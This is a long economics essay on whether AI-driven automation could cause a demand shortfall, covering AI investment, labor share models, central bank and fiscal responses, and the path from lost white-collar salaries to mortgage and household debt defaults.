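Brett Winton, who debated Shah on The Brainstorm, argued that the money that firms save on wages goes into data centers and the growth of AI companies. Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion a year in early 2026, about 2 percent of American GDP. Albrecht says this boom and the memo's collapse in demand can't happen at the same time.

The boom in the memo is too small to support that objection. Its data-center spending is $600–800 billion a year, at most $150 billion more than Citadel Securities reported for 2026. The memo's 10-point fall in the labor share would move $2.8 trillion from workers to owners in Albrecht's $28 trillion economy. If each dollar moved reduces consumption by 50 cents, as in the payroll example with no price cuts, the first-round loss is $1.4 trillion. AI investment would have to triple to fill that gap by itself.

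CitriniResearch also argues that AI spending would survive a slump because firms buy AI to cut their operating costs, so weaker sales make them want more of it. This could plausibly sustain AI suppliers' revenue, but it would add little to total demand because each customer's total spending shrinks even as its AI budget grows.

In a version of Imas's model with investment, firms start by investing 15 percent of output. In the extreme case where the labor share falls to 5 percent, they would have to invest more than 50 percent to keep output at its starting level of 100. If they still invested only 15 percent, output would settle at about 37. If they invested 30 percent, it would settle at about 49.

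Korinek (2025) takes seriously the possibility that AI could create an enormous demand for investment, rather than a shortage of demand. In *Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI*, a presentation to a European workshop on financial stability, he imagines two parallel economies, one of humans and one of AI agents. Money, chips, talent and energy flow into the AI economy, where better AI helps to build still better AI. At the time of the presentation, sales of access to AI models had reached about $10 billion a quarter, six times as much as a year earlier.

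An AI economy could keep growing even if it bought mostly from itself. When one AI company buys computing time from another, the payment doesn't directly add to GDP, which counts only final purchases. New chips, data centers and power plants do count, as investment. If households bought $100 billion less and the AI economy built $100 billion more, total demand would be unchanged. The people who had served those households would still need other work, and chip factories might not hire many of them.

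Interest rates would help to show whether a shortage of demand or a rise in defaults was the closer danger. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, full employment requires lower rates in the long run. In Korinek's takeoff scenario, firms want so much capital that rates surge. There is then no general shortage of demand, but displaced workers have to refinance their debts at higher rates, and Korinek expects more defaults among households, firms and governments.

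Investment won't make up for lost wages if investors lose confidence or run out of worthwhile projects. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute considers AI spending fragile and thinks it could fall sharply. He also thinks rising share prices have so far supported American spending more than AI investment has, and disappointment with AI could cause both share prices and investment to fall.

### Profits that a few firms save

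In *On that AI “doom loop”* (2026), Neil Shearing, chief economist of the research firm Capital Economics, argues, like Albrecht and Barro, that one company's lost revenue is usually a saving for another company or a household. But he calls it "a plausible risk" that a few technology firms could capture the benefits of AI as excess profits and try to save those profits. Spending and income would then fall across the economy, unemployment would rise, and prices would come under downward pressure.

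In this case, the $80 in the payroll example never reaches customers, because an AI supplier with little competition charges its clients nearly as much as the workers did and leaves them little savings to pass on. If the supplier buys government bonds with the money, the seller of the bonds then has it and may also buy financial assets rather than goods. Demand recovers only when someone along the chain borrows or spends to buy new goods, which lower interest rates normally encourage.

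AI companies are investing on a huge scale in 2026, so the risk Shearing describes would be greater later. If the industry ends up with a few dominant firms and enough data centers, its profits could continue after most of the construction stops. Shearing would then have governments tax the excess profits and spend the money. Shah wants a similar tax sooner. In Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), he calls for taxing windfall gains from AI and warns that rising unemployment will otherwise reduce consumption.

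Citadel Securities sets much stricter conditions for a lasting slump. It would require faster adoption, nearly total replacement of labor, no response from governments, negligible investment and unlimited growth in computing power. The condition on replacing labor is too strict. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, people still do more than half of the tasks during the slump, although that slump requires a fixed real interest rate.

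### How quickly the replacements arrive

On The Brainstorm, Shah agreed with his opponents that AI could make the economy much richer, but he worried that office workers would lose their jobs faster than the economy could absorb them. If firms displace a fraction *d* of the workforce each year, and each person needs *T* years to find comparable work, then after *T* years the share of workers still waiting is *d* × *T*, so faster displacement leaves more people waiting at once.

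| Workers displaced each year | Comparable work after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% waiting | 1.5% waiting | 5% waiting |
| 1% | 1% waiting | 3% waiting | 10% waiting |
| 2.5% | 2.5% waiting | 7.5% waiting | 25% waiting |

The first row is roughly the pace of automation that Acemoglu and Restrepo found for the decades after 1947. Shah told Bloomberg that firms might cut 5 percent of white-collar workers. CitriniResearch counts half of employment as white-collar, so this would be 2.5 percent of all workers, or about 4 million people in the United States. A single cut of that size would be manageable if most of those workers found similar work within a year. If firms made the same cut every year and workers took three years to find new jobs, 7.5 percent of the workforce would be out of work, in addition to ordinary unemployment.

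Adjustment has sometimes taken longer than a working life. During early industrialization in Britain, output per head grew while wages stagnated, a period the economic historian Robert Allen named Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels. In a 2009 article, Allen estimated that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages only 12 percent. In an email reported by Lichtenberg, Allen said he thought the American and British economies had been in another such pause since the early 1970s.

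Engels' pause is better evidence of hardship than of a demand shortfall. British output kept growing for those sixty years because factory owners invested much of their profit and sold large amounts of cloth abroad. Investment replaced the missing consumption long before wages caught up, but a household with a thirty-year mortgage could not have waited that long for its wages to rise.

Adoption of AI seemed fairly gradual in early 2026. Citadel Securities found in survey data that the share of Americans using AI daily at work was "unexpectedly stable". It expects adoption to follow an S-curve, in which growth slows as the remaining uses become less profitable. But the survey asks people how often they use AI, so it would miss both an agent that works without a human user and the person it replaced. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, still saw no significant effect on the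 American labor market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

The technology improves much faster. Korinek (2025) reports that the computing power used to train leading models grows more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms make each unit of it about 2.5 times as effective. Together, these increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. Firms can't reorganize at that speed, and Albrecht points out that a hospital can't replace its nurses during a mid-year budget review. Software subscriptions are easier to change, so office jobs could disappear in a few years even if hospitals took decades to reorganize.

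AI might also speed up job creation. Bloch says the internet economy took 10 to 15 years to absorb the workers it displaced. In his story, unemployment peaks at 5.8 percent and starts falling within months, because AI makes it cheap to start a business. Citadel Securities found that applications to start businesses were rising rapidly in early 2026. Shah expects the new companies to employ far fewer people per dollar of revenue than the old ones, but he still thought the CitriniResearch scenario was less likely than the 16 percent chance that traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave it in March 2026.

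## Can central banks and governments fill the gap?

A central bank would normally cut its interest rate when total spending falls, but the one in Fornaro and Wolf's slump doesn't. They agree that it should, but think full employment may require a burst of inflation in the first years of automation and, later, an interest rate below the lower bound.

### Why prices may rise first

Automation leaves fewer tasks for workers. Firms will employ everyone in those tasks only if labor gets cheaper relative to what it produces, so real wages have to fall for a time. Money wages don't fall while everyone has a job, so prices have to rise. People usually expect AI to lower prices instead, because firms can make more at the same cost.

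In the model, the real wage is the labor share times output, divided by employment. With Fornaro and Wolf's numbers, the automated share of tasks rises from 0.40 to 0.415 in the first year, so the labor share falls from 60 to 58.5 percent. Output at full employment rises by only about 0.35 percent, because firms have not yet built the new machines. So the real wage must fall by 2.2 percent, and prices rise by the same amount.

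A central bank that refused to accept any inflation would have to keep interest rates high enough to reduce employment by about 4 percent that year. The economy could then have an unusual combination of fast productivity growth, a weak labor market and pressure on prices.

The inflation is temporary. As firms add capital, workers become more productive and real wages recover, and inflation then drops slightly below target. More productive automation would also cause less inflation. If output at full employment rose by 2.6 percent in the first year instead of 0.35 percent, prices would not need to rise. The problem is therefore worst with the "so-so technologies" mentioned earlier, which replace workers but save little.

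### When the rate cannot fall far enough

As in the earlier full-employment case, the natural interest rate rises during the investment boom and falls afterward. If expanding quickly is costly for firms, the rate may fall from the start.

A central bank controls the return on safe assets that people can sell easily, which pay less than factories and machines. Fornaro and Wolf assume a difference of 5 percentage points at the start, which puts the real policy rate at 0.5 percent before automation. After automation, the real return on capital is 4.7 percent, and full employment requires a real policy rate of about −0.4 percent, which is below the lower bound of zero they assume.

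The table shows the long-run results from solving the model's equations with their parameters.

| Case | Real policy rate | Output | Workers' income | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.5% | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Rate stays fixed | 0.5% | 93 | 53 | 87 |
| Rate falls to the lower bound | 0% | 102 | 58 | 94 |
| Rate can go below zero | −0.4% | 110 | 63 | 100 |

A difference of half a percentage point turns a slump into slight growth, though workers still end up poorer than they were at the start. Such sensitivity is as implausible here as it was for small gaps in spending.

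The lower bound matters in this calibration partly because it applies to the real interest rate. If people expect 2 percent inflation, a central bank can reach a real rate of −2 percent by cutting its nominal rate to zero, which is lower than it would need to go. If people expect prices to fall, a nominal rate of zero leaves the real rate above zero. A central bank with a credible inflation target and a policy rate well above zero therefore has much more room to cut than the table suggests, unless the labor share falls by much more than 3 points.

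### How strong is the link to the labor share?

Cho and Williams's estimates, introduced earlier, give a rough idea of how much further. Their post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, tests whether the American labor share and the natural rate moved together by chance, as any two declining series might. They find strong evidence of a stable long-run relationship. This result holds when they allow for a time trend and when they end the data in 2005, before the labor share's sharp drop around the 2007–2009 recession. The evidence is weaker when they use only the part of the natural rate that comes from trend growth, so other influences, such as how much people save, seem to matter too.

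In CitriniResearch's scenario, the labor share falls by 10 points. By Cho and Williams's ratio, a 2.5-point fall in the labor share goes with a one-point fall in the natural rate, so the natural rate would be 4 points lower, or about −3 percent. With 2 percent inflation, the Federal Reserve would need a policy rate of −1 percent. A 7.5-point fall in the labor share would be enough to bring the required policy rate down to zero.

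This calculation reverses the original equation, in which the labor share adjusts to the natural rate and closes half of any gap in about nine months. A common cause may have moved both the labor share and the natural rate, so their historical correlation can't show what would happen if AI lowered the labor share while speeding up growth.

### What central bankers expect

In 2026, American central bankers worried more about inflation than about missing demand. Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in May, had argued before his appointment that AI would raise productivity so much that the Fed could cut rates without raising prices. According to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, almost 60 percent of 45 economists in a University of Chicago poll expected a negligible effect on inflation and the neutral rate within two years. (The neutral rate is central bankers' usual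 name for the natural rate.)

The Fed raised rates in September for the first time since 2023. In October, Warsh called AI spending a "shock" that was reaching demand before supply, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). Two officials raised the possibility of a half-point increase in December from a range of 3.75 to 4 percent, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Consider Bigger December Rate Hike* (2026).

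This inflation is weak evidence for Fornaro and Wolf's mechanism, in which prices rise because displaced workers are worth hiring only at lower wages. Fed officials blamed data center construction, which had raised the prices of chips, electricity and copper, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). The war in Iran had also made oil more expensive. But the investment boom matches the first stage of Fornaro and Wolf's model, when the natural rate rises.

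Some officials expect interest rates to stay higher. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November that permanently faster productivity growth could raise rates by making firms want to invest more. In a February speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Michael Barr (2026) of the Fed's board added that households might save less because they expected higher lifetime earnings. He therefore thought the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates".

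Barr disagrees with Fornaro and Wolf mainly about who will receive the gains. If most workers expect higher pay, they have reason to save less, but saving rises if the gains go to people who are already rich. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Barr's colleague on the board, Lisa Cook (2026), thought the neutral rate might be higher than before the pandemic because of AI investment, but could fall later if well-off people received a larger share of income.

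Cook and Barr also doubt that lower rates would help everyone who loses a job to AI. A translator who loses her job because nobody needs human translators may need retraining more than stronger demand. Barr calls this structural unemployment and warns that officials may struggle to distinguish it from cyclical unemployment, which rate cuts can reduce. Mistaking structural unemployment for weak demand causes inflation, and the opposite mistake leaves people idle who could have worked.

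Officials may not recognize the change quickly either. John Williams of the New York Fed said in May that an economy at the start of a lasting productivity shift tends to behave as if the shift were temporary, according to Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026).

### Subsidies for employment

Fornaro and Wolf recommend that governments subsidize wages or cut taxes on labor, and have capitalists pay for it. This lowers firms' labor costs, which holds down prices, and raises the income of workers, who spend nearly all of it.

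In the model, a subsidy of about 2 percent of wages would keep everyone employed without any cut in the interest rate. It would cost capitalists about 1.2 percent of output, assuming they kept spending as much out of their wealth. It would also lower prices by about 2 percent, nearly canceling their first-year rise. Firms would still automate, since the subsidy is much smaller than the 23 percent they save on each task.

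Long-run output would be 107 instead of 110, because a subsidy, unlike a rate cut, doesn't make investment cheaper. The subsidy's effect on investment depends on whether the economy has idle workers. At full employment, the extra consumption competes with investment for the same resources, so the central bank has to raise rates and firms build less. In a slump, stronger sales give firms a reason to build more. A government that introduced the subsidy too early could therefore slow the investment that eventually raises wages.

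A payroll tax cut can take effect quickly. In December 2010, Congress cut workers' Social Security tax by 2 percentage points, and take-home pay rose within weeks. Because the cut went to employees rather than employers, it supported spending but didn't directly make workers cheaper to employ. Neither kind of cut gives money to people without jobs.

### What the tax and benefit system does by itself

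Governments provide some help without passing a new law, because people who lose income pay less tax and may qualify for unemployment benefits. Economists call these tax and benefit changes automatic stabilizers. For professionals, most of the help comes from paying less tax.

The product manager in CitriniResearch's story earned $180,000 a year, or about $3,460 a week. California's maximum unemployment benefit in 2025 was $450 a week, normally for up to 26 weeks. It would have replaced 13 percent of her pay, for a total of $11,700 over 26 weeks. The benefit stops once she takes a job at $45,000. Her pay is then $135,000 a year lower, but under the 2026 federal tax rules for a single employee, her income and payroll taxes fall by about $39,000, so she loses about $96,000 after tax.

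The government loses that $39,000, plus about $10,000 that her employer paid in payroll tax. How much the government recovers depends on what the employer does with the roughly $194,000 it no longer spends on her. If all of it became taxable profit, the 21 percent corporate tax would bring in $41,000, leaving the government about $9,000 short, and any tax shareholders paid on dividends would reduce that shortfall. If the employer spent half of it on AI, and the supplier owed no tax because it could write off its data centers, the shortfall would be about $29,000.

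If competition forced the employer to pass all its savings on to customers through lower prices, the government would lose the full $49,000, because customers pay no income tax on the money they save. Lower prices are therefore the worst case for tax revenue, even though they are one of the best ways to restore demand without government help.

*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an IMF note on a December 2025 scenario exercise, warns that governments could lose labor tax revenue just as social spending rises. Social insurance tied to employment may also cover fewer people. The US federal government is vulnerable because it raises over 80 percent of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, and less than a tenth from corporate tax. It can borrow to cover a shortfall, but nearly all states have to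 balance their budgets. If their tax revenue falls, they have to raise other taxes or cut spending, which weakens demand further.

Borrowing may also become more expensive. Barhoumi and colleagues point out that investors who expect very fast growth could push up real interest rates before the growth arrives, which would hurt governments with large debts. They found little sign that markets expected this.

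### How long emergency payments take

The United States has sent cash to most households in several downturns, with widely different delays.

| Episode | Law signed | First payments | Time after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 tax rebates | June 7 | Late July | About seven weeks |
| 2008 stimulus payments | February 13 | Late April | About ten weeks |
| 2020 pandemic payments | March 27 | Mid-April | About two weeks |

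In 2020, the government could send money straight to many bank accounts. Unemployment benefits were slower for people outside the ordinary system, and self-employed workers in some states waited until May or June.

If AI displaces workers, the law could take longer to pass. Everyone could see in March 2020 that businesses had closed. A slow loss of professional jobs would be harder to notice, especially if output kept growing and families lived on savings. Congress acted within weeks of the start of the December 2007 recession, which was unusually good timing, but the committee that dates American recessions did not confirm the recession until a year later. Chen's stress test includes a simulation of delayed policy.

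The economist Claudia Sahm has proposed avoiding the political delay by sending payments automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its low in the previous year. This would work well in an ordinary recession, but it could miss the product manager. She has lost three-quarters of her pay, but she doesn't count as unemployed because she works as a driver. A trigger based on total wages would reflect her loss.

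Households also spend only part of the payments in the first few months. *Consumer Spending and the Economic Stimulus Payments of 2008* (Parker, Souleles and colleagues, 2013) estimated that households spent between 50 and 90 percent of the money within about three months. Researchers who later reworked the estimates got figures closer to 30 percent. At 30 percent, the government would have to send more than three dollars to raise spending by one dollar in that quarter.

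### Cash, wage insurance or shares?

If the aim is to support spending soon, cash is the best of the three. A government can pay it to people without jobs and direct it to those who will spend it. If the government borrows the money, later taxpayers bear the cost. If it taxes rich owners instead, spending still rises, as in the small economy at the start. The per-task automation tax discussed earlier could also provide some of the money, but firms that automated less would pay less tax.

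Wage insurance replaces part of the pay people lose when they take a lower-paid job. The American program for workers displaced by trade, which stopped accepting new groups in 2022, offered it to workers aged 50 and over. It replaced half of the lost pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The extra taxes they paid and the savings on other benefits covered the program's cost.

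Most of these people could find other work in a functioning labor market. In a general slump, there may be too few jobs for wage insurance to subsidize. Insuring professionals would also be expensive. Covering half of the product manager's loss would cost $67,500 a year. She would have been ineligible for the old program if she was under 50. If many people like her took driving jobs sooner, they could also push down drivers' pay sooner, as happens in CitriniResearch's story.

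Shares would protect people more directly against AI that shifts income from wages to profits, because shareholders gain from the same change that eliminates workers' jobs. But it would be difficult to give workers enough shares in time. Alaska's voters created a fund in 1976 to invest part of the state's oil revenue, and residents received their first dividend in 1982. The federal government now puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, but the oldest of these children won't turn 18 until 2043.

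Zandi puts share prices at about 19 times yearly earnings, so a household would need about $380,000 in shares to have a claim on $20,000 of profits a year. A government could borrow money to buy shares for people, leaving taxpayers with the risk that share prices fall. It could also require companies to issue the shares, which would take part of existing shareholders' wealth.

| Measure | How soon it supports spending | Who receives it | Who pays |
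|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | Weeks after a law passes | Anyone the law covers | Later taxpayers, or owners if taxed now |
| Wage insurance | After people find new jobs | Displaced workers with lower pay | Taxpayers, unless earlier returns to work cover the cost |
| Employment subsidy | Weeks, through payrolls | Employers and people with jobs | Owners of capital, in Fornaro and Wolf's version |
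| Wider share ownership | Years or decades | Everyone who receives shares | Taxpayers or existing shareholders |

A government could combine two of these, using cash for the first years while it builds up a fund whose dividends later replace part of the cash, as long as it doesn't rely on the fund for protection before the fund is large enough.

### Contracts that share losses in advance

Cash helps a borrower make a fixed payment, but some contracts lower the payment when income or prices fall. Governments and lenders would have to introduce these contracts before a slump, because lenders have little reason to accept new risk once losses have begun.

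Student loans provide the best evidence. Since 1989, Australian graduates have repaid government loans through the tax system, with no payments due in years when their income is below a threshold. In the United States, borrowers can ask to have their payments based on income. In *The Impact of Income-Driven Repayment on Student Borrower Outcomes*, Herbst (2023) found that enrolling in such a plan reduced the share of borrowers behind on their payments by 22 percentage points. In *Insurance versus Moral Hazard in Income-Contingent Student Loan Repayment*, De Silva (2023) found that some Australians worked less to stay below the threshold, but judged that the insurance against low income was still worthwhile.

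Private lenders face a harder problem because people who expect high incomes avoid such loans. In 1971, Yale University offered students loans that each borrower repaid with a share of income until the whole group's debt was cleared. Successful graduates paid to leave the plan early and others stopped paying, so the remaining borrowers kept paying for decades until Yale canceled their debt. A government can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same terms, but taxpayers then bear the losses.

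A mortgage could avoid the incentive to work less if its payments followed average pay in the borrower's region or occupation instead of the borrower's own pay. In the earlier example, a household's pay and other prices both fell 10 percent, and its fixed mortgage payment forced it to buy 4 percent less. If the payment also fell 10 percent, the household could buy as much as before. The lender would receive fewer dollars, but each would buy more. The product manager, whose pay fell 75 percent, would still be in trouble, because an index covers only the losses that borrowers share. She would need other insurance for the rest.

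Linking mortgage payments to prices instead of wages can make a downturn worse. Most Icelandic mortgages were linked to consumer prices when the country's banks and currency collapsed in 2008. Inflation raised what households owed while their real wages fell, and the government later wrote off part of the debt. If AI raises prices first, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model, price-linked mortgages would become harder to pay just as people lost their jobs. Payments on ordinary adjustable-rate mortgages would also rise if the central bank raised interest rates to contain that inflation.

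Adjustable payments help borrowers when interest rates fall. In *Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default*, Fuster and Willen (2017) studied American borrowers whose adjustable rates dropped after 2008, and estimated that halving the payment reduced by about 55 percent the rate at which they fell behind. These borrowers' payments fell automatically, whereas someone with a fixed-rate mortgage has to refinance to benefit, and lenders usually want to see a paycheck first.

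Contracts that protect borrowers pass the losses on to lenders. *Financial Fragility with SAM?* (Greenwald, Landvoigt and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2021) models mortgages whose payments follow house prices. In the model, tying payments to national prices made the financial system more fragile and bailouts more expensive, because all lenders lost money at once in a housing bust. The system became safer when payments followed local prices instead, since lenders could offset losses in one place with gains in another.

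The same distinction would apply to mortgages linked to pay. If AI lowered office salaries in San Francisco while nurses' pay rose in Cleveland, a lender with loans in both cities could absorb the loss. But if AI lowered pay almost everywhere, lenders would need much more capital to survive and would probably charge for that risk from the start.

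## How would lost salaries reach mortgages and other household debts?

Few American mortgages adjust payments to the borrower's income. A lender checks the borrower's salary when it makes the loan, and the usual contract then fixes the monthly payment for up to thirty years. A thirty-year, $500,000 loan at 6.5 percent costs about $3,160 a month whether the borrower gets a promotion or loses their job. Fixed payments normally favor borrowers because wages tend to rise over the life of the loan, but after a lasting fall in pay, the same payment takes up a larger share of income.

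### Fisher's debt deflation

The American economist Irving Fisher explained how fixed debts can deepen a slump in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933). People with too much debt sell assets and cut their spending to repay it. Prices fall, so each dollar they still owe is worth more goods. Profits fall too, firms lay people off, and more debtors have to sell. Fisher estimated that between 1929 and early 1933 Americans reduced their debts by about 20 percent in dollars, while the purchasing power of a dollar rose by about 75 percent. Measured in goods, the debt that remained was

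0.80 × 1.75 = 1.40

times the original, or 40 percent larger after all that repayment. "The more the debtors pay, the more they owe," he wrote.

Cheaper goods cause this problem only for debtors whose money income also falls. Suppose a household earns 100 and pays 25 on its mortgage. If AI makes everything else it buys 10 percent cheaper and its pay stays the same, the remaining 75 buys 11 percent more, and the mortgage is no harder to pay. In the earlier example, where pay fell 10 percent along with prices, the household could buy 4 percent less.

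Chen assumes that the loss of income outweighs the gain from lower prices. He thinks this is more likely if companies keep the savings from AI as profit, and if households spend heavily on housing, healthcare and education, where AI may cut costs least. He acknowledges that strong competition could weaken the crisis.

House prices matter more to a mortgage lender than any other price. If many families who have lost salaries have to sell their homes in the same city, they lower the value of their neighbors' homes, and Fisher's spiral can operate there even while grocery prices rise. Fisher's remedy was to raise the general price level back to its level when people borrowed. That would raise the average borrower's pay, but it would do little for someone whose occupation has disappeared.

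### Chen's default formula

Chen compares a borrower's income with the payments due on the borrower's debts. The ratio between them is the debt-service coverage ratio, *r*. A borrower who earns 1.5 times the payments has an *r* of 1.5. Income also varies unpredictably, by an amount that Chen calls *σ* and sets at 0.20, or roughly 20 percent in a typical year. In his formula, the borrower defaults if income drops below the payments, which has a probability of

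*P* = Φ(−ln *r* / *σ*).

Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. With *r* at 1.5, ln *r* is 0.405, so income would have to be about two standard deviations below normal, which happens about 2 percent of the time. The table extends Chen's example to other losses.

| Lasting loss of income | Coverage ratio | Further drop that would cause default | Default risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 33% | 2% |
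| 10% | 1.35 | 26% | 7% |
| 20% | 1.20 | 17% | 18% |
| 30% | 1.05 | 5% | 40% |
| 40% | 0.90 | Already below | 70% |

The risk of default rises faster than the loss because small setbacks are much more common than large ones. At first, only a rare disaster would make the borrower default, but after a 30 percent loss, a missed bonus would be enough. Further losses add less and less to the risk after a loss of about 36 percent, by which point most such borrowers have defaulted.

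The average default risk therefore depends on how income losses are distributed. If every borrower in a group lost 3 percent of income, the average risk would rise from 2 to 3 percent. If one in ten lost 30 percent and the others lost nothing, total income would fall by the same amount, but the average risk would be 6 percent. Less predictable pay also raises the risk, even if average pay stays the same. With *σ* at 0.30, a borrower with a coverage ratio of 1.5 has a default risk of 9 percent.

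The starting ratio is odd for the "prime" borrower Chen describes, because it means two-thirds of income goes to debt payments. American lenders rarely allow more than half. For someone who spends 40 percent of income on debt, the formula gives a default risk of only 0.3 percent after a 30 percent loss of income, and 13 percent after a 50 percent loss. But the formula also assumes that people will spend all their income on debt before defaulting, leaving nothing for food or taxes. The example makes more sense if "income" means what remains after taxes and basic living costs. A 20 percent pay cut would then usually reduce the coverage ratio by more than 20 percent.

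Chen's starting risk, at least, is close to reality. The New York Fed reported that mortgage balances were becoming seriously delinquent (at least 90 days late) at a yearly rate of 1.5 percent in mid-2026.

### What happens when borrowers lose their jobs

Borrowers who lose their jobs default far less often than Chen's formula implies. According to TBBW's *If AI Replaces White-Collar Jobs, It Will Create a Chain Reaction*, a Philadelphia Fed study found average default rates of 2.4 percent for employed borrowers and 8.5 percent for unemployed ones. The formula reaches 8.5 percent after an income loss of only 12 percent, and unemployment usually costs a household much more than that. The formula leaves out savings, a spouse's pay, unemployment benefits and the possibility of selling the house.

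Suppose a family bought a house for $625,000 with 20 percent down and still owes $500,000. If the price hasn't changed and selling costs 6 percent of the price, the family can sell, repay the loan and keep $87,500. If the price has fallen by more than about 15 percent, a sale no longer covers the loan. Economists therefore often describe foreclosure as having a "double trigger", meaning that the borrower can't make the payments and can't sell for enough to repay the debt.

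Falling house prices alone seldom cause foreclosure. *Negative Equity and Foreclosure* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2008) followed Massachusetts homeowners who owed more than their homes were worth in the early 1990s. Fewer than 10 percent lost their homes to foreclosure.

Missed mortgage payments depend more on events such as job loss than on house prices. In *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, Ganong and Noel (2023) studied defaults by borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth. They attributed 70 percent of these defaults entirely to events such as job loss, 24 percent to such an event combined with the low house price, and only 6 percent to the price alone. Having plenty of home equity therefore does more to protect the lender from a loss than to keep the family from falling behind on payments.

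Savings let households keep paying their debts for a while after losing a salary. The JPMorgan Chase Institute found in *Trading Equity for Liquidity* (2019) that borrowers with less than one monthly mortgage payment in the bank defaulted several times as often as those with at least three. High earners usually have more savings, but these could shrink. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) reports that fear of losing a job to AI rose sharply between December 2024 and December 2025, and that more workers expected to save less in the year ahead.

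Unemployment benefits also help. Hsu, Matsa and Melzer (2018) estimated in *Unemployment Insurance as a Housing Market Stabilizer* that expanded benefits prevented more than 1.3 million foreclosures during and after the Great Recession. Benefits would do less for CitriniResearch's product manager, because hers would replace 13 percent of her pay.

In CitriniResearch's scenario, professionals first borrow against their homes, withdraw retirement savings and run up credit card debt while still paying the mortgage on time. This order is plausible, and it would make mortgage delinquencies a late warning, because most of the lost spending would come earlier, from families who were still paying. A family that stops paying has more money for other spending until the lender forecloses, so default briefly supports consumption at the lender's expense.

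### From defaults to a wider crisis

Suppose workers displaced by AI owe 10 percent of all mortgage debt. If their default rate rose from 2.4 to 8.5 percent, the overall rate would rise by about 0.6 percentage points. If they all lost 30 percent of their income and Chen's formula were right, it would rise by 3.8 points. The overall rate is currently 1.5 percent, so it would reach roughly 2 percent in the first case and 5 percent in the second. The comparable rate exceeded 8 percent in the Great Recession, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Where Are Mortgage Delinquencies Rising the Most?* (2026).

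Job losses on that scale would be painful but would not by themselves cause another crisis like 2008. Chen says a systemic crisis would also require lasting income losses that hit many similar borrowers at once and that they can't offset by changing their loans.

Whether savings are enough depends on how long the loss lasts. If the product manager's mortgage takes a quarter of her old salary, it costs $45,000 a year, which is everything she earns as a driver. Suppose her family needs another $5,000 a month for other expenses and has $60,000 saved. The savings will run out after a year unless she finds a comparable job first. If she finds one after six months, the family will still have half the money.

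When many borrowers in one place lose income together and try to sell their homes to buyers who fear for their own jobs, prices will fall, and a sale may no longer cover the mortgage. In CitriniResearch's scenario, house prices have fallen 11 percent in San Francisco, 9 percent in Seattle and 8 percent in Austin by June 2028. The borrowers there put 20 percent down, so on those figures most could still sell and repay their loans unless they had borrowed more against the house. When the scenario ends, a full mortgage crisis has not begun, and prices are just short of the point where further falls would be most dangerous to lenders.

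Easing the terms of a mortgage can make up for a moderate loss of pay. Extending the $500,000 loan from 30 to 40 years lowers the payment from $3,160 to about $2,930, and also cutting the rate to 4 percent lowers it to $2,090, a third less than the original payment. Homeowners who borrowed at about 3 percent in 2020 or 2021 have less to gain. They pay about $2,110 on a loan of the same size, and a new 40-year loan at 6.5 percent would raise that payment.

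American unemployment reached almost 15 percent in April 2020, but mortgage delinquencies fell during the pandemic to what Liberty Street Economics calls "artificially low levels" because the government sent people money and borrowers could postpone payments. Most people who lost their jobs soon went back to similar ones. Postponing payments for a year would help borrowers much less if their old salaries never returned.

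### Houston and Detroit

In both Houston and Detroit, a dominant industry shrank and local incomes fell with it. Houston lost more than one in eight of its jobs between 1982 and 1987, as oil prices slid and then collapsed. Chen says house prices there fell 30 percent. He says Detroit's fell 40 percent during the 2000s, and that foreclosure rates tripled as carmakers declined. He gives no source for these figures. The S&P/Case-Shiller index for the Detroit area fell further, by nearly half between its peak and 2011.

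Price drops of that size would wipe out a 20 percent down payment, so both triggers for foreclosure were present. But the effect of lost pay can't be isolated in either city, because Houston's builders had put up far more homes and offices than the city could fill, and Detroit also suffered from the nationwide problems with subprime lending.

Houston's slump caused losses well beyond the city, although it did not bring down the national housing market. According to the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, 425 commercial banks failed in Texas during the 1980s, including nine of the state's ten largest bank holding companies. Loans to oil companies and commercial property developers caused much of the damage, so a regional slump can ruin lenders even if most homeowners keep paying their mortgages. Federal deposit insurance then shifted much of the loss outside Texas.

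Chen writes that if AI displaces workers mainly in technology and finance centers such as San Francisco, Seattle, Austin and New York, mortgage stress would appear there first. Several cities with expensive houses and large loans would then slump at the same time. Lenders with mortgages all over the country could absorb one slump like Houston's more easily than four at once, and losses would be harder to contain if office work shrank in every large city.

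### American household debt in 2026

American households owed a record $19.1 trillion at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Debt Sets $19.1 Trillion Record as Delinquencies Rise* (2026). The table combines those balances with New York Fed figures for the share that becomes seriously delinquent each year.

| Type of debt | Owed, September 2026 | Becoming seriously delinquent, mid-2025 | Mid-2026 |
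|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $13.37 trillion | 1.29% | 1.52% |
| Home equity credit lines | $0.48 trillion | 1.15% | 1.15% |
| Car loans | $1.73 trillion | 2.93% | 3.00% |
| Student loans | $1.66 trillion | 12.88% | 7.83% |
| Credit cards | $1.29 trillion | 6.93% | 6.97% |
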